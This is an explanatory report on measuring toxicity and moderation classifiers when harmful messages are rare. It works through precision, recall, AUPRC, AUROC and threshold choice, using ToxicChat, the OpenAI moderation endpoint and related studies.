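# Evaluating toxicity classifiers when harmful messages are rare: AUPRC, precision and recall

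## What do precision, recall and AUPRC measure?

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether a message is harmful, for example because it abuses someone, makes a threat or asks for dangerous instructions. Websites use these classifiers to moderate comments. Chatbot companies use them to block harmful prompts before the language model answers, or harmful answers before the user reads them.

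Most messages that toxicity classifiers process are benign. In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, and found that 7.10% were harmful. That share is the dataset's prevalence. When prevalence is low, some common metrics stop being informative, and others start to give conflicting results.

Researchers mostly evaluate toxicity classifiers with precision, recall and AUPRC. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes both across every possible cutoff for flagging a message.

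### Scores, thresholds and the four counts

A classifier usually produces a score and then a decision. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free public classifier, returns both for each of 13 categories of harm. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the endpoint flags it only for violence.

A classifier flags a message when its score reaches a threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) expresses this rule as a function that equals 1 (flag) if the score s(x) is at least the threshold τ, and 0 (pass) if it is lower. Raising τ reduces the number of messages flagged.

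Take ten messages, three of them harmful, with these invented scores from highest to lowest: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The harmful messages stand at ranks 1, 3 and 6. A threshold of 0.70 flags the top three, and every message then falls into one of four groups:

- True positives (TP) are harmful messages that the classifier flags. There are two, at ranks 1 and 3.
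- False positives (FP) are benign messages that it flags. There is one, at rank 2.
- False negatives (FN) are harmful messages that it passes. There is one, at rank 6.
- True negatives (TN) are benign messages that it passes, here the remaining six.

Statisticians call the two-by-two table of these counts a confusion matrix. The basic measures are all ratios of its entries. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the formulas.

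| Measure | Formula | With the top three flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all messages | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Recall (true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all messages | 8/10 = 0.80 |

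Precision and recall have the same numerator, but precision divides it by the number of flagged messages and recall by the number of harmful ones. Both numbers are three here, so precision and recall are equal. This happens whenever a classifier flags exactly as many messages as are harmful, which search-engine researchers call the break-even point. The false positive rate is the share of benign messages that are flagged, so a classifier can have a low false positive rate and still have poor precision if benign messages are plentiful enough.

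Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. Flagging all ten messages raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 0.30. F1 combines the two into one number using the harmonic mean, because an ordinary average would score this strategy too highly. The ordinary average of 0.30 and 1 is 0.65, while F1 is 0.46. The gap widens as the target class gets rarer. In an example from an information-retrieval textbook hosted by Stanford's natural language processing group, one document in 10,000 is relevant, and returning every document gives an ordinary average of about 50% but a harmonic mean of 0.02%.

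A real moderation tool can have high precision but low recall. In 2023, Lin and colleagues tested the OpenAI moderation endpoint using its yes-or-no flag and found a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%. The ordinary average of the two is 48%, but F1 was 20.6%, much closer to the lower figure.

F1 loses information. In the ten-message example, flagging the top six messages instead of the top three catches every harmful message, but precision falls to 1/2 and false positives rise from one to three. F1 is 2/3 in both cases, even though someone who cares mainly about missed threats would prefer flagging six and someone who cares mainly about wrongly blocked users would prefer flagging three.

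### Why accuracy misleads when harm is rare

Researchers often evaluate classifiers by accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it.

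When harmful messages are rare, though, a classifier can have high accuracy without flagging anything. The test half of ToxicChat contains 4,721 benign prompts and 362 harmful ones (7%), so a classifier that passes every prompt is 92.9% accurate. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero.

Every useful detector's accuracy therefore falls in the top seven percentage points. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) measured four detectors on this test set, using the threshold that gave each one its highest accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 94.6% to 97.7%, while AUPRC ranged from 54% to 91%. The lowest-scoring detector used only the score that the language model Llama 2 gave to "Cannot" as the first word of its reply. Its accuracy of 94.6% was less than two points higher than the accuracy of flagging nothing.

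There are two reasons for this. Accuracy counts true negatives, which far outnumber all other outcomes when harm is rare, while precision and recall leave them out. Accuracy also gives both kinds of error the same weight, so one missed threat counts as much as one false alarm, which Flores and colleagues note is rarely a reasonable assumption. Accuracy can even stay the same when results get worse. In a twenty-item example by Saito and Rehmsmeier, cutting the positives from ten to five lowers precision from 0.6 to 0.33 but leaves accuracy at 0.6.

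### Tracing the precision-recall curve

Each threshold gives one pair of precision and recall values. To see what other pairs the classifier can produce, we can start with the threshold above the highest score and lower it past one message at a time. This gives ten pairs for the ten messages.

| Messages flagged | Score of the last one | Its label | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
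| 1 | 0.95 | harmful | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 | 0/7 |
| 2 | 0.90 | benign | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 0.80 | harmful | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| 4 | 0.60 | benign | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| 5 | 0.50 | benign | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| 6 | 0.40 | harmful | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 | 3/7 |
| 7 | 0.30 | benign | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/3 | 4/7 |
| 8 | 0.20 | benign | 3/8 = 0.38 | 3/3 | 5/7 |
| 9 | 0.10 | benign | 3/9 = 0.33 | 3/3 | 6/7 |
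| 10 | 0.05 | benign | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/3 | 7/7 |

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* explains its saw-tooth shape by how each newly flagged message changes the two measures. A benign message lowers precision without changing recall, so the curve drops straight down. A harmful message raises recall and, unless precision is already perfect, raises precision too, so the curve moves up and to the right. In the example, precision starts at 1, falls to 0.50, rises to 0.67, falls to 0.40, rises to 0.50 and then falls to 0.30. The final value equals the prevalence because the classifier has by then flagged every message.

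Each point on the curve represents a specific classifier with one threshold and one confusion matrix (Davis and Goadrich, 2006, *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*). This report uses "operating point" to mean the recall, precision and false positive rate at one threshold.

AUPRC is the area under this curve. The usual estimate of it is average precision, which needs only the rows where a harmful message appears. Precision there is 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and so

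average precision = (1 + 2/3 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.72.

The machine-learning library scikit-learn computes the same thing in a slightly different form. Its documentation, scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, gives the formula AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ, where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the nth threshold. Recall rises by 1/3 at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and stays put everywhere else, so seven of the ten terms are zero and the other three add up to 0.72. (Other rules for joining the points give other areas, which matters most when a classifier produces only a few distinct scores.)

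Average precision also depends on harmful messages far down the list. If the third harmful message were at rank 10 instead of rank 6, its term would shrink from 1/2 to 3/10 and average precision would fall to 0.66. Precision and recall with the top three messages flagged would not change.

An AUPRC of 0.72 is precision averaged over levels of recall, including levels at which nobody may want to run the classifier. It does not mean that 72% of flagged messages are harmful, and no row of the table has a precision of 0.72.

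A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (Su, Yuan and Zhu, 2013) shows that, in a large dataset, a random ranking's AUPRC equals the prevalence, which is 0.30 here. With only ten messages, three of them harmful, the mean over all possible orders is about 0.45, so 0.72 is less impressive than it looks.

### AUROC for the same ranking

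AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, is an older and more common summary than AUPRC. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which are the last two columns of the table. Davis and Goadrich proved that, for a given dataset, the ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same confusion matrices except where recall is zero, so the curves differ in their axes.

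AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, and Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, uses this interpretation to calculate it by hand. Three harmful and seven benign messages form 21 pairs. The harmful message at rank 1 outscores all seven benign ones, the one at rank 3 outscores six, and the one at rank 6 outscores four. So 17 of the 21 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

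AUROC weights every pair equally, so swapping a benign message with the harmful one directly below it adds 1/21 anywhere in the list. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence. The 0.81 and the 0.72 are therefore on different scales, and the higher figure does not mean that the classifier is better at what AUROC measures.

### What depends on order and what depends on the scores themselves

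Average precision and AUROC depend only on how the scores in the table order the messages. Suppose an update to the classifier halves every score, so the list now runs 0.475, 0.45, 0.40 and so on. The order is the same, so average precision is still 0.72 and AUROC is still 0.81. But a threshold left at 0.70 now flags nothing, so recall falls from 2/3 to zero. Moving the threshold to 0.35 restores the old decisions.

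Researchers call AUPRC and AUROC threshold-free or rank-based metrics. Precision, recall, false positive rate, F1 and accuracy are single-threshold metrics. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *LxCIM*, note that rank-based metrics stay the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order, which is useful for comparing classifiers that score on different scales. But they add that the results can be hard to match to the decisions a model makes.

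A more demanding family of metrics treats each score as a probability. A classifier does well on these only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the messages it scores at 0.7 are harmful. Halving a calibrated classifier's scores would ruin its calibration but leave its AUPRC unchanged.

Precision and recall do not always depend on the score values either. If moderators have time to review three messages a day and take the three with the highest scores, only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would not change precision or recall. Flores and colleagues associate AUPRC with decisions like this, where the number of flags is limited but not known exactly. An automatic filter, however, classifies each message as it arrives, before the others can be ranked, so it has to compare the score with a threshold fixed in advance.

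Published results sometimes include AUPRC but not precision or recall. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that returns both scores and yes-or-no flags, but its only performance figures are AUPRC values on text, which range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These values measure how well the scores rank messages within each category, but developers can't use them to calculate what share of harmful messages the flags catch. Developers who set their own thresholds may also need to adjust them later, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time".

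## What happens to precision and AUPRC as harmful messages become rarer?

A toxicity classifier's precision falls when it moves, with the same threshold, to a website where harmful messages are rarer, because it has fewer harmful messages to catch and more benign ones to flag by mistake. AUPRC averages precision over levels of recall, so it falls too. Both effects are large at the prevalences that companies report for live traffic, many of which are below 0.1%.

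### Precision as a function of prevalence

Three quantities determine precision: the prevalence p, the recall R and the false positive rate F. In a large set of messages, a share p is harmful and the classifier flags a fraction R of it, so true positives make up p·R of all messages. The remaining 1 − p are benign and the classifier flags a fraction F of them, so false positives make up (1 − p)·F. Dividing the true positives by everything flagged gives

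precision = p·R / (p·R + (1 − p)·F).

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec et al., 2020) derives the same formula from Bayes' theorem, treating precision as the probability that a flagged message is harmful.

Take a classifier that flags 39% of harmful messages and 1% of benign ones. This is what it would flag in 100,000 messages at four prevalences:

| Prevalence | Harmful messages flagged | Benign messages flagged | Precision | F1 |
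|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19,500 | 500 | 97.5% | 0.56 |
| 7.1% (as in ToxicChat) | 2,769 | 929 | 74.9% | 0.51 |
| 1% | 390 | 990 | 28.3% | 0.33 |
| 0.04% | 16 | 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.03 |

Between the top row and the bottom one, false positives only double, but true positives fall by a factor of 1,250.

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, rewrites the formula for precision using r, the ratio of harmful to benign messages. It follows that the odds that a flagged message is harmful are r × R/F. For this classifier R/F is 39, so a flag multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 39 at any prevalence. At a prevalence of 2.5%, or one harmful message for every 39 benign ones, the odds after a flag are even, so half of all flags are wrong, and at lower prevalence most of them are.

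Better recall can't raise precision much. At a prevalence of 0.04%, a classifier that caught every harmful message but flagged 1% of benign ones would have a precision of 3.8%. To reach 50% precision with recall still at 39%, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.016%, or one benign message in 6,400. In *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, Brabec and Machlica (2018) show that with one positive for every 100 negatives, perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate, half of all detections are false alarms. They conclude that people working on such tasks should look at false positive rates below 1%.

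### Which metrics change and which stay the same

Recall is calculated only from the harmful messages and the false positive rate only from the benign ones, so neither depends on how rare harmful messages are. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* by deleting a random half of the positive examples. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, while precision falls.

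AUROC stays constant for the same reason. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that it equals one minus the average false positive rate, with the threshold set at the score of each harmful message in turn. In the ten-message example from the previous section, those false positive rates were 0/7, 1/7 and 3/7. Their average is 4/21, which gives the same AUROC as counting pairs did, 17/21 or 0.81. This calculation doesn't use prevalence, but the corresponding formula for AUPRC does.

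Suppose each of the seven benign messages in that example arrives ten times, with the same score each time. Prevalence drops from 30% to 4.1%. AUROC is still 0.81, because 170 of 210 pairs are in the right order. But precision at the three harmful messages is now 1, 2/12 and 3/33 instead of 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so average precision falls from 0.72 to 0.42.

Williams checked the formula on simulated data. He trained a classifier on two overlapping clouds of points and plotted its precision-recall curve for a test set with 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. He then used the formula to predict the curve for a test set with 500 positives. The prediction agreed well with the curve he measured, and he attributes the remaining differences to the smaller sample.

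The drop can also be large on real data. In *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) trained a model to predict who advises whom in a university department. Its AUPRC was 0.851 on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but 0.330 on the original test set, which had 24 negatives for every positive.

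All of this assumes that the mix of messages within each class stays the same, which is often untrue in moderation. If a site bans its most blatant abusers, prevalence falls, but the remaining harmful messages are also harder to recognize, so recall and AUROC may fall too. It is hard to tell these two effects apart from AUPRC alone. Siblini and colleagues describe a fraud detection system whose AUPRC declined over time while the share of fraudulent transactions was also falling. The decline in AUPRC did not show whether the system had become worse at recognizing fraud or fraud had just become rarer.

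The prevalence in the test data is what matters here. Williams argues that changing the prevalence in the *training* data should only shift a probabilistic classifier's scores, which moves the threshold without changing the set of operating points. This theoretical argument is about class balance and doesn't cover a classifier that learns too little because it was trained on too few harmful examples.

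Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers scores higher. At a prevalence of 7.1%, the classifier in the table has a higher F1 than a more cautious one that flags 30% of harmful messages and 0.1% of benign ones (0.51 against 0.46). At 1%, the cautious one has the higher F1 (0.43 against 0.33), because its precision is still 75%. Brabec and colleagues show that AUPRC can reverse in the same way, with two classifiers whose order switches between prevalences of 10% and 0.1%. They warn that researchers could exploit this by picking a prevalence at which their own method scores higher. A reversal in AUPRC is possible only if the two ROC curves cross, because a classifier whose curve is at least as high everywhere has at least as much precision at every level of recall, whatever the prevalence.

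### The chance level and the minimum of AUPRC

The chance level of AUPRC is the prevalence, p. A random classifier flags harmful and benign messages at the same rate, so F equals R and the formula gives a precision of p at every level of recall.

The worst possible ranking still scores above zero. Boyd and colleagues consider a classifier that places every benign message above every harmful one. By the time it flags its first harmful message it has flagged all the benign ones, so F is 1 and precision at recall R is p·R / (p·R + 1 − p). No classifier can do worse than this at any level of recall. The area under that curve is

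minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) / p.

| Prevalence | Minimum AUPRC | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.307 | 0.500 |
| 31% (as in the OpenAI moderation dataset) | 0.174 | 0.310 |
| 7.1% (as in ToxicChat) | 0.036 | 0.071 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.010 |

When harm is rare, the minimum AUPRC is about half the prevalence and can be ignored. In balanced datasets, it is a substantial part of the score. Boyd and colleagues calculate that removing negatives until prevalence rises from 1% to 50% adds about 0.3 to the minimum, with no change to the model. Average precision has a slightly different minimum on a small dataset because it is a sum over the harmful messages instead of an area. The worst ordering of the ten messages gives an average precision of 0.22.

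An AUPRC of 0.4 can therefore be good or bad. Boyd and colleagues compare two prediction tasks from a film database. About half of the examples are positive in a task that predicts people's gender, compared with about 5% in a genre task. A score of 0.4 is worse than guessing on the gender task but reasonably high on the genre task. Averaging AUPRC over such tasks is misleading for the same reason, and so is averaging it over moderation categories if some are much rarer than others.

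Boyd and colleagues suggest a normalized AUPRC, which subtracts the minimum possible AUPRC and divides by one minus that minimum, so that scores run from 0 to 1 at any prevalence. However, random guessing would still score 0.28 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.04 at 7.1%. In the university example, the normalized scores were 0.785 on the balanced test set and 0.316 on the original one, a gap nearly as large as before normalization.

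### Recomputing precision at a chosen prevalence

A more direct remedy is to measure recall and the false positive rate on the available test set, then put the prevalence of interest into the precision formula. Doing this at every threshold gives a new precision-recall curve and AUPRC.

Published figures are often enough to estimate a classifier's precision at a different prevalence, for a single threshold. Lin and colleagues measured a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7% for the OpenAI moderation endpoint on ToxicChat, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.17%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 41% at a prevalence of 1%, and under 3% at 0.04%.

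Siblini and colleagues get the same result by reweighting the false positives. If the test set has prevalence p and the target prevalence is p₀, each false positive is counted p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p)) times. In the ten-message example, with a target prevalence of 1%, each false positive counts as 42.4. Flagging the top three messages, two of which are harmful, then gives a precision of 2 / (2 + 42.4), or 4.5%, instead of 67%. They call this "calibrated" precision, which is unrelated to calibrated scores.

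Some researchers instead delete messages at random until the test set has the target prevalence. In Siblini and colleagues' test on credit-card fraud, the average result over 1,000 repetitions of this process was very close to the formula's. But the result from a single reduced test set can be far off. Brabec and colleagues took a set of photographs in which 0.1% showed agamas, a kind of lizard, and randomly reduced it to 5,000 photographs with a prevalence of 1%, 30 separate times. Because the precision-recall curves varied considerably, Brabec and colleagues recommend keeping all the data and using the formula.

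The right prevalence depends on where the classifier will run. Siblini and colleagues recalculated precision-based metrics at an arbitrary 50% prevalence on four datasets where fewer than 1% of examples were positive. The recalculated metrics ranked models more like AUROC than like the original metrics, because moving to 50% removes most of the weight of false positives. They advise staying close to the real prevalence. That may be unknown or vary, so *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends drawing the curve for the prevalence expected in the target population, and possibly for several others.

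Recomputed precision is very sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. On a test set the size of ToxicChat's test half, the endpoint's rate of 0.17% means only about eight false positives. If the true rate were twice as high, precision at a prevalence of 1% would be 26% instead of 41%. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its precision is uncertain over a range of at most 0.10 when both rates are known to within a tenth of their value, but that range can reach 0.31 when the false positive rate is known only to within half its value.

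The formula also can't correct for a test set whose benign messages differ from those in live traffic. Many datasets contain benign messages chosen because they look harmful, and a classifier will wrongly flag these more often than ordinary messages. Recomputed precision would then be too low. It could be too high if live traffic contains kinds of benign text that the dataset lacks.

### Precision-recall-gain curves

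Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, propose changing the axes. They object that AUPRC takes an ordinary average of precision, although F1 uses a harmonic mean. They also object that the baseline moves with prevalence. Their baseline is a classifier that flags everything, which has a precision of p and a recall of 1. Any classifier whose precision or recall is below p has a lower F1 than this, so they rescale both measures to run from 0 at p to 1 at perfection:

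precision gain = (precision − p) / ((1 − p) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − p) / ((1 − p) × recall).

On these axes, a classifier that flags everything is always at the bottom right corner, with a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1. Operating points with equal F1 lie on a straight line. The area under the curve is linearly related to the expected value of a rescaled F1, if the operating points are averaged in a particular way. Flach and Kull found that ordinary AUPRC can easily favor models with a lower expected F1, which is their main argument for switching to these axes.

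The new axes do less to make datasets comparable. Williams shows that precision gain simplifies to 1 − F/R, which doesn't depend on prevalence at all. Recall gain simplifies to 1 + r(1 − 1/R), which does. For the classifier with 39% recall and a 1% false positive rate, precision gain is 0.97 at every prevalence. Recall gain is 0.88 at a prevalence of 7.1%, 0.98 at 1% and 0.999 at 0.04%, even though the classifier misses 61% of harmful messages each time. (At 50% it is negative, and Flach and Kull leave such points off the plot.)

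This makes the curve least useful where harm is rarest. At a prevalence of 0.04%, a classifier can have both gains close to 1 even though 98.5% of its flags are wrong. Siblini and colleagues call the area under the curve "hardly usable in extremely imbalanced settings". They make the area independent of the test set's prevalence by calculating both gains at a fixed reference prevalence, but this again requires choosing a prevalence.

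### How rare is harm in real traffic?

The most detailed public figures for language-model traffic come from OpenAI's paper on building its moderation model, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts included self-harm content and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. In a separate random sample of production traffic, 3.4% of texts had at least one undesired label.

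These figures are from before ChatGPT became popular. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the prevalence of ChatGPT messages that indicate a mental-health risk. Many of these messages are cries for help and not toxic, but detecting them poses the same statistical problem. The last column of the table gives the precision calculated from the formula at each prevalence for the classifier with 39% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

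| Source | What was counted | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov and colleagues | Any undesired label | 3.4% | 58% |
| Markov and colleagues | Sexual content | 1.49% | 37% |
| OpenAI | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| Markov and colleagues | Self-harm | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Markov and colleagues | Hateful content with threats | 0.017% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.4% |

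How rare harm is therefore depends on how many kinds of it a classifier has to detect. Prevalence is a few percent for a filter that covers all undesired content, not far below ToxicChat's, but it may be a hundred times lower for a detector of one severe category.

Labeled datasets contain a larger share of harmful messages than real traffic because random samples contain so few. Markov and colleagues compared random sampling with active learning, in which the current model helps choose which texts people label. Active learning raised the share of texts with an undesired label from 3.4% to about 40%, and the share of hateful threats from 0.03% to 0.67%. Their method partly selected texts that the model scored above a threshold or close to 0.5, so the benign texts in such a sample are also likely to be harder to classify than average.

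Social networks report similarly low figures. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Both shares had risen by about 0.05 percentage points since the end of 2025, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* puts bullying and harassment at 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook. These figures describe what people saw after Meta had removed the content it caught, so harmful content may make up a larger share of everything users post.

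Estimates this small are unreliable. In Markov and colleagues' random sample, the self-harm rate was 0.09%, about twice the 0.04% they give elsewhere. The experiment added only about 2,000 texts in each of three rounds, so 0.09% is around five texts. Changes in method can affect estimates as much as chance does. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* that reported nudity on Instagram rose because measurement improved, not because views increased.

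Counting a classifier's flags is a particularly bad way to estimate prevalence. At a true prevalence of 0.04%, the classifier in the table would flag 1.02% of messages, about 25 times the true share. Subtracting the expected false positives helps only if the false positive rate is known to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. OpenAI gives a similar warning with its own estimates. It compares them to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

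Precision can still be high at low prevalence if the false positive rate is low enough. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* states that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, and that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Earlier that year, Meta had raised the thresholds of its automated systems and, in some cases, begun to require several layers of review before a removal. Higher thresholds usually lower recall, which leaves more harmful content up.

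## Why can a classifier with a good AUPRC miss most harmful messages at its threshold?

AUPRC depends only on the order of a classifier's scores, while recall at a threshold depends on how many harmful messages score above it. A classifier can therefore rank most harmful messages above most benign ones, yet score most of the harmful ones below its threshold. For example, *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUPRC of 0.604 for the OpenAI moderation endpoint on ToxicChat, about eight times the chance level, but the endpoint's own flag caught only 14.5% of the harmful prompts.

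### Two sets of scores with the same AUPRC

Suppose we replace each score s with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function, so higher scores stay higher. A message scores at least τ before the change exactly when it scores at least g(τ) afterwards, so the two thresholds flag the same messages and give the same precision and recall. Each point on the precision-recall curve therefore has a new threshold but stays in the same place, which leaves the area under the curve unchanged.

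The ten-message example from the first section shows how much recall can change in the process. The odds of a score s are s / (1 − s), so a score of 0.80 has odds of 4. Dividing the odds of every score by 12 and converting the results back to scores gives the last column of this table. For example, 0.80 gets odds of 1/3 and becomes 0.25.

| Rank | Label | Original score | Score with odds divided by 12 |
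|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 2 | benign | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 4 | benign | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 5 | benign | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 6 | harmful | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 7 | benign | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 8 | benign | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 9 | benign | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | benign | 0.05 | 0.004 |

With the original scores, a threshold of 0.5 flags the top five messages, so recall is 2/3 and precision is 2/5. With the new scores, the same threshold flags only the top message, so recall falls to 1/3 and precision rises to 1. Average precision is 0.72 in both cases because the harmful messages are still at ranks 1, 3 and 6. Recall can fall to zero, as it did in the first section when we halved every score.

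AUPRC therefore puts no lower limit on recall at a fixed threshold. It does say something about the best threshold available. Suppose no threshold has an F1 above f. Solving the F1 formula for precision shows that precision at recall R can be at most fR / (2R − f) when R is above f / (2 − f), and at most 1 when R is lower. Integrating over all levels of recall gives

AUPRC ≤ f + (f²/2) × ln((2 − f) / f).

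In the example, the best F1 is 2/3, so AUPRC can't exceed 0.82. The inequality is more useful in the other direction, where a published AUPRC gives a minimum for the best F1 the classifier could reach at any threshold. If the published F1 is below that minimum, a different threshold would give a higher F1.

### The OpenAI moderation endpoint on ToxicChat

The endpoint returns a score for each category of harm, but AUPRC requires a single score per prompt, so Xie and colleagues used the highest category score. They calculated precision and recall from the endpoint's overall yes-or-no flag, which had a precision of 81.5%, a recall of 14.5% and an F1 of 0.246. An AUPRC of 0.604 means that some threshold on the highest category score must give an F1 of at least 0.47, nearly twice as high.

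Hu and colleagues also found that the flag produced too many false negatives, so they too switched to the highest category score and tried many thresholds. Their AUPRC was 0.631, but only 14.9% of harmful prompts scored above 0.5, almost the same share as the flag had caught in the other test. They then measured recall at several false positive rates. The test set had 362 harmful and 4,721 benign prompts, so we can turn those rates into counts and calculate precision.

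| Operating point | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false positive rate | 22 | 5 | 82% | 6.1% | 0.11 |
| The endpoint's flag | 53 | 12 | 81.5% | 14.5% | 0.25 |
| 1% false positive rate | 141 | 47 | 75% | 39.0% | 0.51 |
| 10% false positive rate | 312 | 472 | 40% | 86.2% | 0.54 |

The flag's row comes from Xie and colleagues, who may have used a slightly different release of the labels, so its counts are approximate. Those counts give a false positive rate of about 0.25%.

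Moving from the flag to a threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches 88 more harmful prompts and wrongly flags 35 more benign ones. Most moderators would probably accept that trade. Raising the rate to 10% catches another 171 harmful prompts but wrongly flags another 425 benign ones.

The threshold's share of the missed harm depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. The flag misses 85.5% of harmful prompts. If the operator tolerates a 1% false positive rate, lowering the threshold would catch another 24.5% of harmful prompts. The other 61% would still be missed because the classifier ranks them below dozens of benign prompts, which no threshold can fix. If the operator tolerates 10%, the threshold accounts for about 72 percentage points of the misses and the ranking for 14. The flag already has a false positive rate of 0.25%, so an operator who can't accept more has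 no room to lower the threshold.

The misses caused by poor ranking are avoidable in principle. Hu and colleagues built their own detector, which uses the probabilities Llama 2 assigns to the possible first words of its reply, and trained it on ToxicChat. At the same 1% false positive rate, it caught 81% of harmful prompts, about twice as many as the endpoint.

Most of the endpoint's AUPRC of 0.604 comes from recall levels above the 14.5% that its flag achieves. Precision can't be higher than 1, so the part of the curve below 14.5% recall has an area of at most 0.145. At least 0.459 must therefore come from thresholds lower than the flag's. A developer who uses only the flag gets no benefit from that part of the ranking.

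The choice of threshold also affects comparisons between methods. Xie and colleagues proposed GradSafe, a detector based on how a language model's gradients respond to a prompt. On ToxicChat, its AUPRC was 0.755, and its F1 at a threshold of 0.25 was 0.707, which was 0.46 higher than the endpoint's. If the endpoint had run at a 10% false positive rate, the difference would have been about 0.16. GradSafe still ranks prompts better, but nearly two thirds of its lead in F1 came from the endpoint's threshold.

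They found similar gaps elsewhere. Perspective API, Google's service for scoring the toxicity of comments, had an AUPRC of 0.487 on ToxicChat but caught only 14.8% of harmful prompts at a threshold of 0.5. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, the endpoint had an AUPRC of 0.779 and a precision of 87.8%, but a recall of 43.0%.

### The same gap when half the prompts are harmful

XSTest is nearly balanced, so a shortage of harmful messages can't explain the gap. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) ran a larger balanced test at Meta. In *Llama Guard*, they introduced a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is safe. They compared it with existing tools on prompts labeled by Meta's red team, which looks for ways to make models misbehave. About 48% of the prompts were unsafe.

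The endpoint's AUPRC on the test portion was 0.764. At a threshold of 0.5, its precision was 87.4% but its recall was only 25.0%. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.4%, and that the endpoint flagged about 14% of prompts when 48% were unsafe. Perspective API did much the same, with an AUPRC of 0.728 and a recall of 21.9%. (Chance level is about 0.48 on this test set, so neither AUPRC is as good as it would be on ToxicChat.)

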